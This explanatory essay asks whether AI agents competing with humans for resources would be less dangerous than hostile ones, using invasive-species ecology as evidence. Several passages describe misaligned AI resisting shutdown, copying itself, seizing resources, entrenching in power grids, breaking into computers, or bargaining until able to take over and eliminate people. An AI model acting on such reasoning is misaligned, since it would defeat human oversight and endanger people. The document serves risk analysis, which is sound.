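# Would AI agents that compete with humans for resources be less dangerous than hostile ones?

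## Competitors, predators and hostile agents: what is being compared

An AI agent is a software system that acts to pursue goals with little step-by-step direction from a person. People who study the risks from very capable agents worry that a hostile agent might set out to kill people. They also worry that an agent might compete with people for resources, taking the energy, land and infrastructure they depend on, with no interest in the people themselves.

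Ecology gives some reason to think that AI agents that compete with humans for resources would be less dangerous than hostile ones. Biologists call a species invasive when humans carry it to a place where it has never lived and it spreads and does harm there. Invasive species that compete with native species have caused far fewer recorded extinctions than those that eat them.

A competitor can kill without touching its rival. A tall plant that spreads its leaves above a short one takes the light, so the short plant grows slowly, sets little seed and may die. Often, though, it survives at the edge of the bed, where some sun still gets in. A predator kills directly and faster. A rat that finds a bird's nest eats the eggs and chicks, and sometimes the sitting adult too.

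### The terms

The tall plant is engaged in what ecologists call exploitative competition, which harms a rival only by using up what the rival needs. In interference competition, an organism secures a resource by directly excluding, attacking or killing a rival. A starling does this when it throws a woodpecker out of a nest hole, and so does an ant colony that wipes out its neighbours and takes their ground. Predation means killing another organism to eat it. A competitor that kills therefore differs from a predator only in that it gains territory rather than food from the killing.

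Incidental killing is killing that happens as a side effect of an activity with another purpose. For example, a farmer who ploughs a field kills voles and nestlings without wanting them dead or benefiting from their deaths.

The distinctions apply to AI with some adjustment. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers and users intend. A resource-competing AI seeks energy, land, materials or computing power that people also need, but has no aim concerning people themselves. A hostile AI acts to kill or harm people, either as an end or as a means. Instrumental hostility is deliberate killing for another purpose, such as removing an obstacle or a possible rival.

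These labels describe what a system is doing and why, and a system can move from one to another without changing its final goal. Suppose an AI is trying to acquire a river valley for its power stations. While it buys up the land, it is competing for resources. If it floods the valley and drowns the people who stayed, the killing is incidental. If it kills them beforehand because they were sabotaging the dam, it is hostile.

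A predator is a poor model for a hostile AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey to survive. This holds best for a predator with one main food, since a rat that also eats seeds and insects can wipe out a bird species and survive. A predator also bears its prey no ill will, and it tends to give up when prey is too hard to find to be worth the search. An AI that wanted everyone dead would not need humans for food, and it could keep searching for survivors. Extinctions caused by rats and cats therefore probably understate what such an agent could do. This widens the gap between the hostile agent and the competitor, but it doesn't make the competitor any less dangerous.

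### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the analogy runs:

1. Invading species that compete with natives rarely drive them extinct, whereas invading predators have often done so.
2. Some misaligned AIs would stand to humans as competitors: they would want the same resources and have no aim concerning people.
3. So those AIs threaten humans less than AIs that set out to kill them.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that whatever limits the damage from invading competitors would also limit the damage from an AI that competes with humans for resources. To support that premise, we need to know why the competitors did so little damage, and we can't learn that from a count of extinctions alone.

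The argument can fail at three points. The first is the extinction record, which may leave out extinctions caused by competition because competition works slowly and leaves no carcass with tooth marks. Some of the extinctions it causes may also be part of an extinction debt, meaning that past changes have made them unavoidable but they have not happened yet.

Native species can outlast a competitor in a refuge, a place or way of life that their rival or predator cannot reach or use. If humans needed a refuge from a capable AI with robots, it is not obvious which places the AI would be unable to use.

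Lastly, an AI that competes with people for resources might also kill them. If it became instrumentally hostile as soon as people got in its way, step 2 would have misclassified it, and even a perfect safety record for invading competitors would be little comfort.

### Why an AI without ill will would want resources

Step 2 assumes that an AI might want what people need while caring nothing about people. This assumption usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. None of this requires malice; the robot would resist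 being turned off because it could no longer play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of them helps with almost any goal, and the goal itself gives the agent no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and claimed only that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

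Bostrom (2012) named the claim and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. Certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a modest final goal may still have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always use more resources to check and recheck the count, as long as using them has no drawback for it and it has nothing better to do with its time.

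He also attached conditions. An agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources if getting them, or turning them into something useful, takes a lot of effort. If it has rivals of similar power, they may already have taken everything within reach. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a very capable agent with no equals, and researchers disagree about whether it holds up when stated formally.

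Both lines of argument treat killing as a possible part of seeking resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, lists the means by which a system would take what others have: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder." Most people see a large moral difference between trade and murder. An agent with no ill will and no scruples would compare them by the resources they required and their odds of success, so its choice would depend largely on how strong it was and how much trouble people could make. Bostrom's conclusion likewise links acquiring unlimited resources with eliminating potential threats. In a footnote, he adds that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. An AI that used human bodies as raw material would be less like a competitor than a predator, such as the rat at the nest, because it would have a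 use for its victims but no ill will toward them.

### Ecology in the debate over AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that "in the long run, AIs could be thought of as an invasive species" (Fox News, *Deception is ‘perfectly within the capacity’ of AI robots*, 2023).

Hendrycks was talking about his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that natural selection acts on anything that meets three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three, since developers copy and adapt the models that do best. The variants that spread best tend to be selfish, by which he means that they propagate themselves, often at the expense of others. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense, without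 intending to.

Hendrycks's biological examples of selfishness without malevolence go beyond the tall plant's kind of competition. One is a liver fluke, which hijacks an ant so that a grazing animal will eat it. Another is lions that kill cubs fathered by other males so they can mate sooner, which is a brutal form of interference. In his account, an agent's lack of malice is no evidence that it won't be violent.

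Bengio and colleagues also think an invasive species is a better comparison than a predator, and a more alarming one. They write that predator and prey occupy different ecological niches, whereas developers explicitly design AI systems to occupy the human niche by doing things that people have traditionally done. Native species that face an invader with large advantages tend to end up in a "diminished role", if they survive at all.

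The extinction records suggest the opposite, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because the two comparisons involve different kinds of predator. Bengio and colleagues contrast the invader with a predator that depends on its prey. In the extinction records, the comparison is between invading competitors and invading predators, and an invading predator may have plenty of other food.

The two-species comparison has since appeared in economics. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) treats humans and survival-driven AI agents as distinct species competing for finite resources, and says the result might be collaboration, conflict or mutual adjustment.

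In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues rejected much of this reasoning. They denied both that extinction comes from a contest for dominance between species and that the more intelligent species wins. They noted that in the Late Devonian, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than a plant. In their account, one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or niche on which the other depends.

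Resource competition therefore stayed on their list, but they claimed that AI "as it stands" does not compete. People supply AI systems with energy, raw materials and chips, and the systems cannot maintain themselves without people. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, so they expected mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. They conceded that if everything were automated, from the mines to the laying of internet cables, an AI might decide that humans were "superfluous or a drain on resources" and kill them. This concession describes no stage between competing with humans and killing them. They thought such an economy was a long way off, and expected each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene.

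The natural reply is that the dependence is real but may not last. It comes from how supply chains work now, and companies and governments have strong reasons to automate them. Hendrycks expects those that hand work to AIs to outcompete those that hold back. He also expects some AIs to work their way into power grids and financial systems, where they would be hard to switch off.

Bengio and colleagues respond more directly to the hope of mutualism. They write that a useful AI too weak to disempower people might well strike a bargain with them, but that the bargain would probably hold only until the AI was capable of a takeover. An AI intent on preserving itself would then have reason to end its dependence on humans, stop them from disabling it and, in the extreme case, eliminate them.

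The essay's point about intelligence also has a gap. The essay says it has no nonhuman example of a more intelligent species driving a less intelligent one extinct, but an analogy with AI would start from the human cases.

Richards and colleagues were largely right that the AI of 2023 depended on people, and the replies do not establish when that dependence would end. But their argument concerns timing and whether people would use their chances to intervene. It offers no reassurance about a resource-competing AI that no longer needs anyone. An AI would not need to own mines to compete for computing power. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, for example, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider misaligned agents that could break into computers and run more agents on them.

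### What "threat" can mean

An AI might drive humans extinct, kill a large share of humanity, or leave people alive but without control of their future. Writers on the subject conflate these outcomes, but Richards and colleagues distinguish between them. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, yet accept that AI systems could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for instance through autonomous nuclear weapons.

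In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks warns that AIs could replace humans as the earth's dominant species, which humans could survive. His paper on natural selection compares humanity's prospects to those of tigers and gorillas, which still exist but depend entirely on humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, describes AIs that become embedded in society and expand their influence in ways people cannot reverse. An AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, could leave nearly everyone alive or everyone dead.

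Extinction records omit losses short of extinction, so a native plant that an invader has driven from 99 per cent of its range still counts as a survivor. Competition often does this kind of harm by lowering the carrying capacity (the largest population that the available resources can support) without bringing it to zero. If the human population suddenly fell from about eight billion to one per cent of that number, some 80 million people would survive and more than 7.9 billion would die, but extinction records would not include the loss.

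## Extinction records: what invading competitors and predators have done

The claim that invading competitors rarely drive native species extinct rests largely on the Red List, a worldwide register of threatened and extinct species kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. In *Species invasions and extinction*, Sax and Gaines (2008) examined the 258 land vertebrates among the 785 species listed as extinct in November 2007. The register listed at least one cause for 204 of them. Sax and Gaines counted how often the causes included predation, competition for resources, or something else, such as habitat loss or pollution. They then repeated the count for the 100 extinctions in which an alien species, meaning one that people had brought in, played some part.

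| Listed cause | All 204 extinctions | The 100 involving alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Predation alone | 69 | 31 |
| Predation with other factors | 85 | 67 |
| Competition with other factors | 18 | 18 |
| Competition alone | 0 | 0 |

Predation contributed to 154 of the 204 extinctions and competition to 18. The right-hand column adds up to more than 100 because some extinctions involved both. Predation contributed to 98 of the 100, so competition can have acted without predation in at most two. In at least 16 cases of competition, something was eating, hunting or infecting the species while a rival took its food or nest sites.

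Sax and Gaines used "predation" for any interaction in which one species gains and the other loses, so it covers human hunting, parasites and infectious disease as well as rats eating eggs. Of the 69 extinctions blamed on predation alone, 38 involved no alien species, and human hunters presumably account for most of those. Sax and Gaines say the pattern holds when they count only animals that eat other animals. Still, 154 to 18 isn't the ratio of damage done by invading rats to damage done by invading rivals.

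### The plants that survived

Plants seem to be the harder test, because people have carried thousands of plant species to places where they compete with natives for light, water and soil. In New Zealand, 2,069 alien plants have become naturalized, meaning that they maintain wild populations without cultivation (Zimmer 2008, The New York Times). New Zealand has lost three of its more than 2,000 native plant species, compared with 38 of its 91 native land birds. Sax and Gaines don't think botanists have missed other plant extinctions, because the country's historical and fossil records are good.

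Other oceanic islands are much the same. On average, they now have about one naturalized plant species for every native one, so their total number of plant species has roughly doubled. Later arrivals don't seem to push out earlier ones either. On Lord Howe Island in the Tasman Sea, only four of the 183 alien plant species that had become naturalized had since disappeared.

North America has over 4,000 naturalized plant species. As of 2002, Davis (2003, *Biotic Globalization*) knew of no native plant that competition from these species had eliminated from even one US state.

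The gap between 38 extinct birds and three extinct plants exaggerates the difference between predators and competitors, though, because plant species are harder to kill off than birds. Introduced deer, goats and possums have also been eating New Zealand's plants, and nearly all the plant species have survived. A browsed shrub can grow back, and a seed can lie in the soil for years before it sprouts.

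The bird record has a different problem as evidence, because many native birds never faced the competitors that later took their place. Sax and Gaines note that on islands, naturalized birds have roughly replaced the native birds that went extinct, but that most of the newcomers invaded after the natives had died out, largely from hunting and introduced mammals. We can't count those natives as having survived competition, and we don't know how they would have fared.

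Freshwater fish come closer to a fair test because the alien and native species actually met. The ecologist James Brown told Zimmer that 40 alien species had established themselves in Hawaii's fresh waters, where all five native species were still present. This evidence covers only one group of islands and five native species.

### Why a competitor tends to stop short

Sax gave Zimmer the simplest explanation: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A rat that can climb to one nest can usually climb to the next, however well the bird feeds there. A competitor wins only where conditions suit it. A plant that overtops its neighbours on deep, damp soil may do badly on a dry ledge, where a slower-growing native can survive. Brown accepts that invaders can push natives out of much of their habitat, but argues that the natives persist in refuges where they are the better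 competitors.

The competitor also depends on the resource it is taking. As an invading plant spreads, it shades its own seedlings, which slows its growth. It may run short of light before it displaces the last native plant. A predator such as the rat is less limited in this way because it has other food.

Another explanation is that resident species have the advantage of arriving first. In one family of ecological models, they have already used up much of what is available, so a newcomer has to get started on what is left. According to Sax and Gaines, this makes residents hard to displace as long as invaders use resources about as efficiently as the residents do. The models don't predict the same protection against a much more efficient invader.

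Part of the gap between invading predators and competitors comes from how vulnerable the prey were. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, write that the most vulnerable species are those found only on islands, which have little experience of mammals that eat them and nowhere to escape to. Birds that evolved without rats, for example, had no defence against them. This vulnerability makes the invading predators' record worse, but it doesn't make competition any milder.

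### Losses short of extinction

Competition looks far more damaging in studies that record any kind of harm. In *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*, Seeburrun, Baider and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 publications on Mauritius, an island in the Indian Ocean. They counted each pairing of a non-native and a native species as one record and found 178 records of harm, including 70 from competition and 32 from predation.

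Grazing and browsing accounted for another 30. Sax and Gaines would have counted these, and four cases of disease, as predation. By their definition, the count in Mauritius would be 70 for competition and 66 for predation.

Most of the harm was population decline. Seeburrun and colleagues graded the records by severity, and in 57 of them non-native plants had reduced the population of a native species. These plants did harm mainly by competing, though some also poisoned the soil or altered the structure of the habitat. In three records, a native species had disappeared locally. Mammals, which mostly ate the native species or their fruit and seeds, had reduced native populations in 43 records. No record of plants or mammals reached the worst grade, irreversible extinction.

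These are counts of what scientists chose to study, so they don't measure the total damage on the island. A single survey of a weedy forest can generate dozens of pairings. The earliest publication dates from 1977, about three centuries after the dodo died out. Hunters and predators had already wiped out some of the most vulnerable animals by then, and a review of modern fieldwork will mostly miss those losses. A list of extinctions, on the other hand, misses species that have declined but survived. Only 4.4 per cent of Mauritius's land still has habitat rich in native species, and invaders have spread heavily there too.

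The same contrast appears worldwide, in much larger numbers. In 2023, IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, published an assessment of invasive species. Its chapter on harm, *Impacts of Invasive Alien Species on Nature, Nature's Contributions to People*, by Bacher, Galil and colleagues, lists competition among the most frequently observed ways invaders affect nature. It also counts 1,215 local extinctions, meaning that a native species vanished from one place but may have survived elsewhere. Invading vertebrates caused 619 of these, invertebrates 394, plants 187 and microbes 15.

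Invading plants have the most documented impacts of any group, 10,091 against 5,182 for vertebrates. Plants caused about one local extinction for every 54 impacts, and vertebrates about one for every eight. Both totals include effects on people, so the rates are rough, but they agree with the Red List that competitors do a great deal of harm and seldom cause extinctions.

This comparison infers what an invader does from its type, which is only partly reliable. Vertebrates compete as well as hunt, goats graze, and some ants kill their rivals. The order also reverses in the sea, where invading plants, a group in which Bacher and colleagues include algae, caused 98 of the 282 local extinctions and vertebrates caused 48. Whatever protects native plants on land evidently works less well on the seabed.

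### How far to trust the count

Few biologists have watched a species from its first decline to its extinction. Sax and Gaines concede that most listed causes of extinction involve some speculation, and Bacher and colleagues warn that assessors rely on expert opinion as well as published studies. Competition is harder to establish than predation, because an assessor who suspects that a rival bird took too much of the food has to know how much food was available, perhaps a century ago.

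Even if competition had contributed to all 54 land-vertebrate extinctions for which the Red List gave no cause, its total would rise only from 18 to 72, less than half of predation's 154. For competition to match predation's total within the 204, assessors would have to have overlooked it in 136 of them. An error that large is hard to believe, even allowing for a strong bias towards visible killers.

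The count of zero extinctions from competition alone is much less reliable. People who bring competitors to an island tend to bring rats, cats and axes too, so there are few places where competition could have acted alone and been recognised as the cause. The zero may reflect how islands were settled more than what competition can do.

Sax and Gaines declined to classify the causes of plant extinctions because they are so speculative. The figures on cause come from vertebrates, whereas the most impressive evidence that natives can live with competitors comes from plants, for which there is no comparable breakdown of causes. Pyšek and colleagues cite a count in which alien species are among the causes of 39 of 153 plant extinctions, but it doesn't separate competition from grazing or disease.

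Bacher and colleagues report that invaders were a significant cause of 186 recorded global extinctions, 90 per cent of them on islands. Island species often have small populations and small ranges, which makes them easy to wipe out by any means. Humans live on every continent and have experience of being attacked, so they should do better against either competing or hostile AI agents. But the species that invaders drove extinct often lived somewhere they couldn't leave, such as an island or a lake, and humans have no other planet to retreat to. If a rival could operate anywhere on Earth, humans would be in the position of an island species, though a very numerous one.

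The most serious weakness in this evidence is that many of the invasions are recent. On the islands that Sax and Gaines studied, there were about seven naturalized plants for every 100 natives in 1860, 52 in 1940 and 107 in 2000. The 1940 figure rests on few surveys, but it suggests that roughly half the alien species have arrived since then, which is a short time compared with the life of a tree. Sax and Gaines accept that extinctions already under way could take hundreds or thousands of years to finish, leaving a large extinction debt. They conclude that we can't tell from the data whether island plants face little risk or whether a large share of them are already on the way out.

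About 3.5 million years ago, when the Arctic warmed, molluscs from the North Pacific invaded the North Atlantic in large numbers. According to Zimmer, Peter Roopnarine and Geerat Vermeij found that the Atlantic's native molluscs suffered no significant drop in diversity and that the total number of species rose. Any delayed extinctions from that invasion would have happened by now. Brown says the fossil record shows the same pattern "over and over and over again".

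The biologist Anthony Ricciardi objected that modern invasions are different in kind, because people move species faster than ever before, and to places they could never have reached, while also heating the climate and clearing habitat. He has a point, and it limits what we can infer from the mollusc record about New Zealand in the year 3000. The record does show that even a large invasion by competitors need not cause mass extinction, even in the long run.

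Later assessments have not overturned the main finding. Pyšek and colleagues, a group of more than 20 invasion biologists who take the threat from alien species seriously, conclude that alien predators are "far more likely" than alien competitors to cause extinctions. Bacher and colleagues say the Red List may understate the damage to snails, since a re-evaluation attributed at least 134 extinctions solely to one introduced predator, the rosy predator snail. Correcting for this would widen the gap between predators and competitors. The newer evidence that competitors are also dangerous comes mainly from figures for decline and for losses at sea.

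### A competitor unlike any on record

In thousands of invasions, species have survived after a successful rival started using the same resources. Anyone who argues that a resource-competing AI would drive humans extinct therefore has to explain what would happen besides competition, or why this rival would be different.

There are good reasons to think that competition from AI would be more dangerous than competition from introduced plants. New Zealand's native plants faced other plants, which also needed soil and sunlight and grew at broadly similar speeds. Sax and Gaines's condition that invaders be about as efficient as residents is the one a highly capable AI would be most likely to break. If such an AI could get far more out of each hectare or kilowatt than people can, it could outbid or outbuild them almost anywhere, and people would gain little from having been there first.

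Unsuitable conditions might also fail to keep an AI out. Pyšek and colleagues describe invading plants that change soil nutrients or the pattern of fires in ways that help them persist and suppress the natives, and some of these changes are difficult or impossible to reverse. Plants can do this only within narrow limits, but an AI with construction machinery could drain a marsh or run a power line into a desert. Its need for energy and materials would still limit it, but nothing in the extinction record indicates that it would reach those limits while people still had enough to live on.

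Averages are also a poor guide to an exceptional invader. Of the 3,515 invasive species with documented impacts, Bacher and colleagues link only 218, about 6 per cent, to any local extinction. At least 44 species are implicated in the 186 global extinctions, and rodents and cats contributed to more than a third of those extinctions. Most invaders of every kind wipe out nothing, but a few do enormous damage. Ricciardi similarly argued that bringing in more species raises the chance of one that "triggers a change in the rules of existence." The AI that worries people is assumed to be unusually capable, so the typical weed is the wrong comparison.

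The North American Great Lakes provide a real example of his concern. The quagga mussel, an invader from Ukraine, makes the water clearer by filtering food from it. More sunlight gets in and algae bloom, then die and rot, using up the oxygen. The bacteria that cause botulism thrive in these conditions. The mussels take up the bacteria, an invading fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and birds eat the gobies. By 2008 the resulting outbreak was killing tens of thousands of birds.

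The mussels killed the birds without eating them or competing with them for food. If an AI killed people in a similar way, the deaths would be incidental, and comparing the records of competitors and predators would give us little warning of them.

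## Field studies: when competing animals kill or destroy habitat

In the field, animals that compete with other species often kill them too, although lists of extinctions give competition and predation as separate causes. Some kill a rival to get its nest hole or patch of grass, and leave the body uneaten. Others kill incidentally, by destroying another species' habitat while they feed.

An AI competing with humans for resources could kill people directly or by destroying their habitat. To kill them deliberately, though, it would need a reason to prefer that to fencing them out, paying them or ignoring them.

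### Driving a rival off its territory

Competition can do severe damage with little or no killing. During the twentieth century, barred owls spread from eastern North America into the western forests where northern spotted owls live. Barred owls are larger, eat many of the same animals and drive spotted owls off their territories. Spotted owls declined as barred owls spread, but people had also logged much of the old forest where spotted owls nest, so the timing alone didn't prove which caused the decline.

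Wiens, Dugger and colleagues (2021), in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*, tested how competition from barred owls affects spotted owls. They killed barred owls in some areas of forest in Washington, Oregon and California, left them alone in others, and compared the spotted owls in both sets of areas before and after the removals. The spotted owl population then fell by only 0.2 per cent a year where they had removed barred owls, compared with 12.1 per cent a year elsewhere, a rate that would halve it in under six years. The removals greatly improved spotted owls' survival and had a smaller effect on how many new birds joined the population.

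A barred owl can shorten a spotted owl's life without killing it, by taking its territory. The spotted owl then loses its hunting ground and nest site, and it may not find others.

### Killing for a nest site

The common myna, a South Asian bird, spread through Israel after escaping or being released from a Tel Aviv zoo in the late 1990s. Like two native birds, the house sparrow and the great tit, it nests in existing holes. *Effects of the Invasive Common Myna (Acridotheres tristis) on Nest Site Competition* (Engel, Izhaki and Charter, 2025) compares nesting in one farming village in 2009–2010, before mynas arrived there, with nesting in 2020–2021. Some nest boxes had a 50-millimetre entrance that all three species could use, and others had a 28-millimetre entrance that only great tits could get through.

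Sparrows had no box that kept mynas out. They nested 52 times in the two earlier seasons and 12 times in the two later ones, and none of those 12 nests produced a fledgling. Great tits moved into the small-entrance boxes, which did keep mynas out. More pairs nested than before, and their success rate in those boxes didn't change significantly. In the large-entrance boxes, the share of pairs that raised any young fell by 36 per cent. Great tits may also have gained from the sparrows' decline, because sparrows, like mynas, throw great tits out of their nests.

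To see how the mynas did this damage, Engel and colleagues filmed inside the boxes in 2022. They kept every entrance small until great tits were incubating eggs, then widened the entrances at 26 of the 52 nests they were filming. Fourteen of the widened nests failed, compared with five of the others.

Mynas caused six of the failures. In five, a myna drove the female out and then preyed on the eggs or chicks. In the sixth, a myna brought in nesting material while the chicks were still there, the parents abandoned the nest, and the chicks starved. Mynas built their own nests on top of all six nests within two weeks.

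Syrian woodpeckers raided five other nests and behaved like ordinary predators. They killed two of the females, often left some eggs or chicks behind, and never nested in the boxes. Mynas, which competed for the boxes, killed more thoroughly in each nest they raided. They left no eggs or chicks alive, presumably because they needed the whole box to nest in.

The study covered only one village, with no comparison village that mynas had never reached. Weather and construction in the village hadn't changed much between the two periods, but other things may have. Engel and colleagues had no nest box that admitted sparrows but kept mynas out, so they couldn't tell how much of the sparrows' decline came from losing nest sites and how much from competition for food. The filmed experiment is stronger evidence because they chose which nests to expose.

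### Carnivores and plant-eaters that kill rivals

A myna that destroys a nest may gain both food and a nest site, so it is hard to tell whether it was hunting or competing. An uneaten victim is better evidence of competition.

Palomares and Caro (1999), in *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, searched the literature for clear cases of one carnivore species killing another and found 97 pairs of killer and victim species. Lions, spotted hyenas and leopards accounted for 68 per cent of deaths among young cheetahs in Tanzania. In California, coyotes and red foxes caused 50 to 76 per cent of the known deaths among radio-tracked kit foxes. Of the 21 killer species with available information, ten always ate at least part of their victims, eight sometimes did, and three never did.

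Whether a predator eats a competitor it kills may depend on what other food is nearby. *Lethal interactions among forest‐grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* cites a study in which a cougar killed a coyote near a carcass and didn't eat it, while cougars ate four coyotes they killed away from carcasses. The paper attributes some uneaten kills to extreme competition over carcasses. It explains uneaten weasels differently, suggesting that predators that hunt by sound may pounce on them by mistake and dislike the taste.

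Scarcity also seems to make killing more likely. Of 36 dated encounters in northern regions, 24 happened between November and March, when prey is harder to find. Palomares and Caro caution that biologists may notice more of these encounters in winter because they track carnivores in snow.

The killer is usually the larger animal, but Donadio and Buskirk (2006), in *Diet, Morphology, and Interspecific Killing in Carnivora*, found that attacks were most frequent when the two species differed only moderately in size. Within this range, attacks were related to how much the species' diets overlapped. *Dietary partitioning of Australia's two marsupial hypercarnivores* puts the dangerous range at about two to five times the size of the smaller species. Attacking an animal of similar size is risky, and a much smaller animal is less likely to eat the same prey.

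Living in groups can allow animals to kill competitors larger than themselves. Among the killers that Palomares and Caro compared, solitary species killed victims averaging about half their own weight, while group-living species killed victims averaging almost four times theirs.

Plant-eating animals can kill their competitors. In Colorado, John Hoogland and Charles Brown watched white-tailed prairie dogs bite ground squirrels to death, drop them and go back to grazing. The two species eat almost the same plants, and the prairie dog is about twice the squirrel's size. Hoogland and Brown describe 101 killings over six years in *Prairie dogs kill ground squirrels to improve reproductive success* (Atlas of Science), and they inferred 62 more from carcasses, according to *It's an herbivore-kill-herbivore world* (Science News). They had studied prairie dogs for four years before they noticed the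 first killing.

Females that killed squirrels had more surviving young over their lifetimes, probably because their families had less competition for food. The number of squirrels a female killed predicted how many of her young survived better than how long she lived did. This is a correlation, so some other factor may have made the same females both better mothers and fiercer, though neither body mass nor age explained the difference.

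Ground squirrels still live in the same meadows, where they get good grazing, shelter in prairie dog burrows and take cover when the prairie dogs give alarm calls. About 96 per cent of the ground squirrels that prairie dogs killed were juveniles, which probably can't run as fast as adults.

Animals whose diets overlap heavily don't always kill each other. *Mesopredator Management* studied red foxes and feral cats whose diets overlapped by 73 to 78 per cent, and found no cat remains in 343 fox droppings and 255 fox stomachs. This method would miss cats that foxes killed but didn't eat. But cat numbers didn't rise when people culled foxes, so foxes probably weren't killing many cats, although the cull was fairly weak. Where killing does happen, *Broad aggressive interactions among African carnivores* (Curveira‐Santos, Gigliotti and colleagues, 2022) argues that competition is only part of the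 cause.

Palomares and Caro found many studies in which killing was rare, sometimes because the weaker species kept out of the way. Cheetahs, for example, avoid places where lions are common. Avoidance can also harm the weaker species if it means giving up good hunting ground. Where the weaker species has nowhere to go, the stronger one may eliminate it locally. Red foxes may have done this to arctic foxes on some islands and at the edges of their range, but arctic foxes survive elsewhere.

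### Ants that clear out the natives

Insects provide the best evidence that competitors can eliminate native species from a place. Clarke and McGeoch (2023), in *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity*, assessed 352 insect species and found evidence of environmental harm for 125. Competition was the most common mechanism, with 244 instances, compared with 135 for plant-eating and 95 for predation.

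Seven ant species, including the Argentine ant and the red imported fire ant, have driven native species to local extinction by outcompeting them. Ants, bees and wasps compete both by using up resources and by attacking or excluding their rivals. The big-headed ant, another of the seven, is a predator as well as a competitor, and has preyed on native species in Hawaii until they disappeared locally.

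None of these losses was a global extinction. Clarke and McGeoch found no irreversible local extinctions by any mechanism, so the natives could in principle return if the invader went away. They also warn that many studies only compare invaded sites with uninvaded ones. A species missing from an invaded site may have moved elsewhere or already been declining for another reason.

About 34 per cent of the studies on the impact of invasive insects found at least a population decline in native species, both on islands and on the mainland. Invaders have caused most global extinctions on islands, but this result suggests that a large landmass doesn't prevent heavy local losses. For people, a local extinction could mean the death or removal of everyone in a country.

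### Destroying habitat by feeding

Deer and goats seldom attack other animals, yet they have done great harm to native species on islands where people introduced them. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* (Bescond--Michel, Bacher and Vimercati, 2025) covers 1,616 recorded cases of harm by large plant-eating mammals, including wild boars. Of these cases, 679 occurred on islands and were strong, meaning that a native population declined locally or suffered worse harm. Only nine of the 679 came from predation. Boars reduced populations of two lizards, three seabirds and a rail, and goats reduced populations of three seabirds.

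Grazing and browsing caused 375 of the other 670, changes to the ecosystem caused 166, and direct physical disturbance, such as trampling, caused 42. Most of the rest combined two or more of these mechanisms.

Not all 670 cases are side effects. Goats eat shrubs for food, so grazing harms the plant much as predation harms prey. The clearest incidental harm is in the 208 cases of ecosystem change and physical disturbance, which are still far more than the nine.

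Deer or goats eat the palatable plants, including tree seedlings, so nothing replaces the old trees when they die, and grass and ferns take over. Animals that fed or nested in the woodland then decline, even though the deer or goats never attacked them.

Bescond--Michel and colleagues found that indirect harm of this kind was more likely than direct harm to reduce a native population. Carnivores were also more likely than herbivores to suffer strong harm, mostly because of changes to the ecosystem or to other species. A grazer can deprive an animal of what it needs to live even if the two eat different food.

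Some native species benefited. Goats reduced the abundance of 66 island plant species and eliminated a native plant locally in three cases, but 13 species became more abundant, mostly ferns and other plants that goats don't like to eat. Bescond--Michel and colleagues also couldn't rule out that researchers prefer to study places where they expect to find damage, though harms outnumbered benefits in the studies that recorded both.

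### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The animals that killed rivals usually wanted much the same things as their victims and were stronger, alone or as a group. Often they also had something worth guarding, such as a nest hole or a carcass. No single study tested these conditions together, and the foxes and cats suggest that wanting the same things may not be enough to lead to killing.

AI systems don't eat, so their needs overlap less with ours than a prairie dog's do with a ground squirrel's. But they do need electricity, land and materials, and a growing AI economy would need more of all three. A large carnivore can ignore a very small one because the two usually hunt different prey. A vastly more capable AI would still need land and power, so it might not ignore people in the same way. Donadio and Buskirk also found that killings between carnivore species accounted for a larger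 share of the victims' deaths when the gap in size was wider.

Whether an AI was stronger than people would depend on timing. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have good reason to avoid a fight. Prairie dogs mostly killed juveniles, and an AI that considered what it could lose in a fight might likewise wait until it could win easily. Many copies of an AI acting together could win fights that one copy would lose, as wolves can in a pack. People can also band together against a stronger opponent. Palomares and Caro mention three coyotes that chased off a cougar.

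The condition most likely to hold for AI is that the resource is worth guarding. Power stations, chip factories and data centres are valuable, stay in one place and are easy to fence, so they are more like nest boxes than open grassland. An AI that occupied them would have reason to keep out anyone who might cut the power.

An AI could keep people out without killing them, though, and it could also pay or threaten them, which a myna can't do. After an eviction, people's safety would depend on whether they had somewhere else to live. The great tits did well because they had boxes with entrances too small for mynas, but an AI with construction machinery could widen the entrance to a human refuge.

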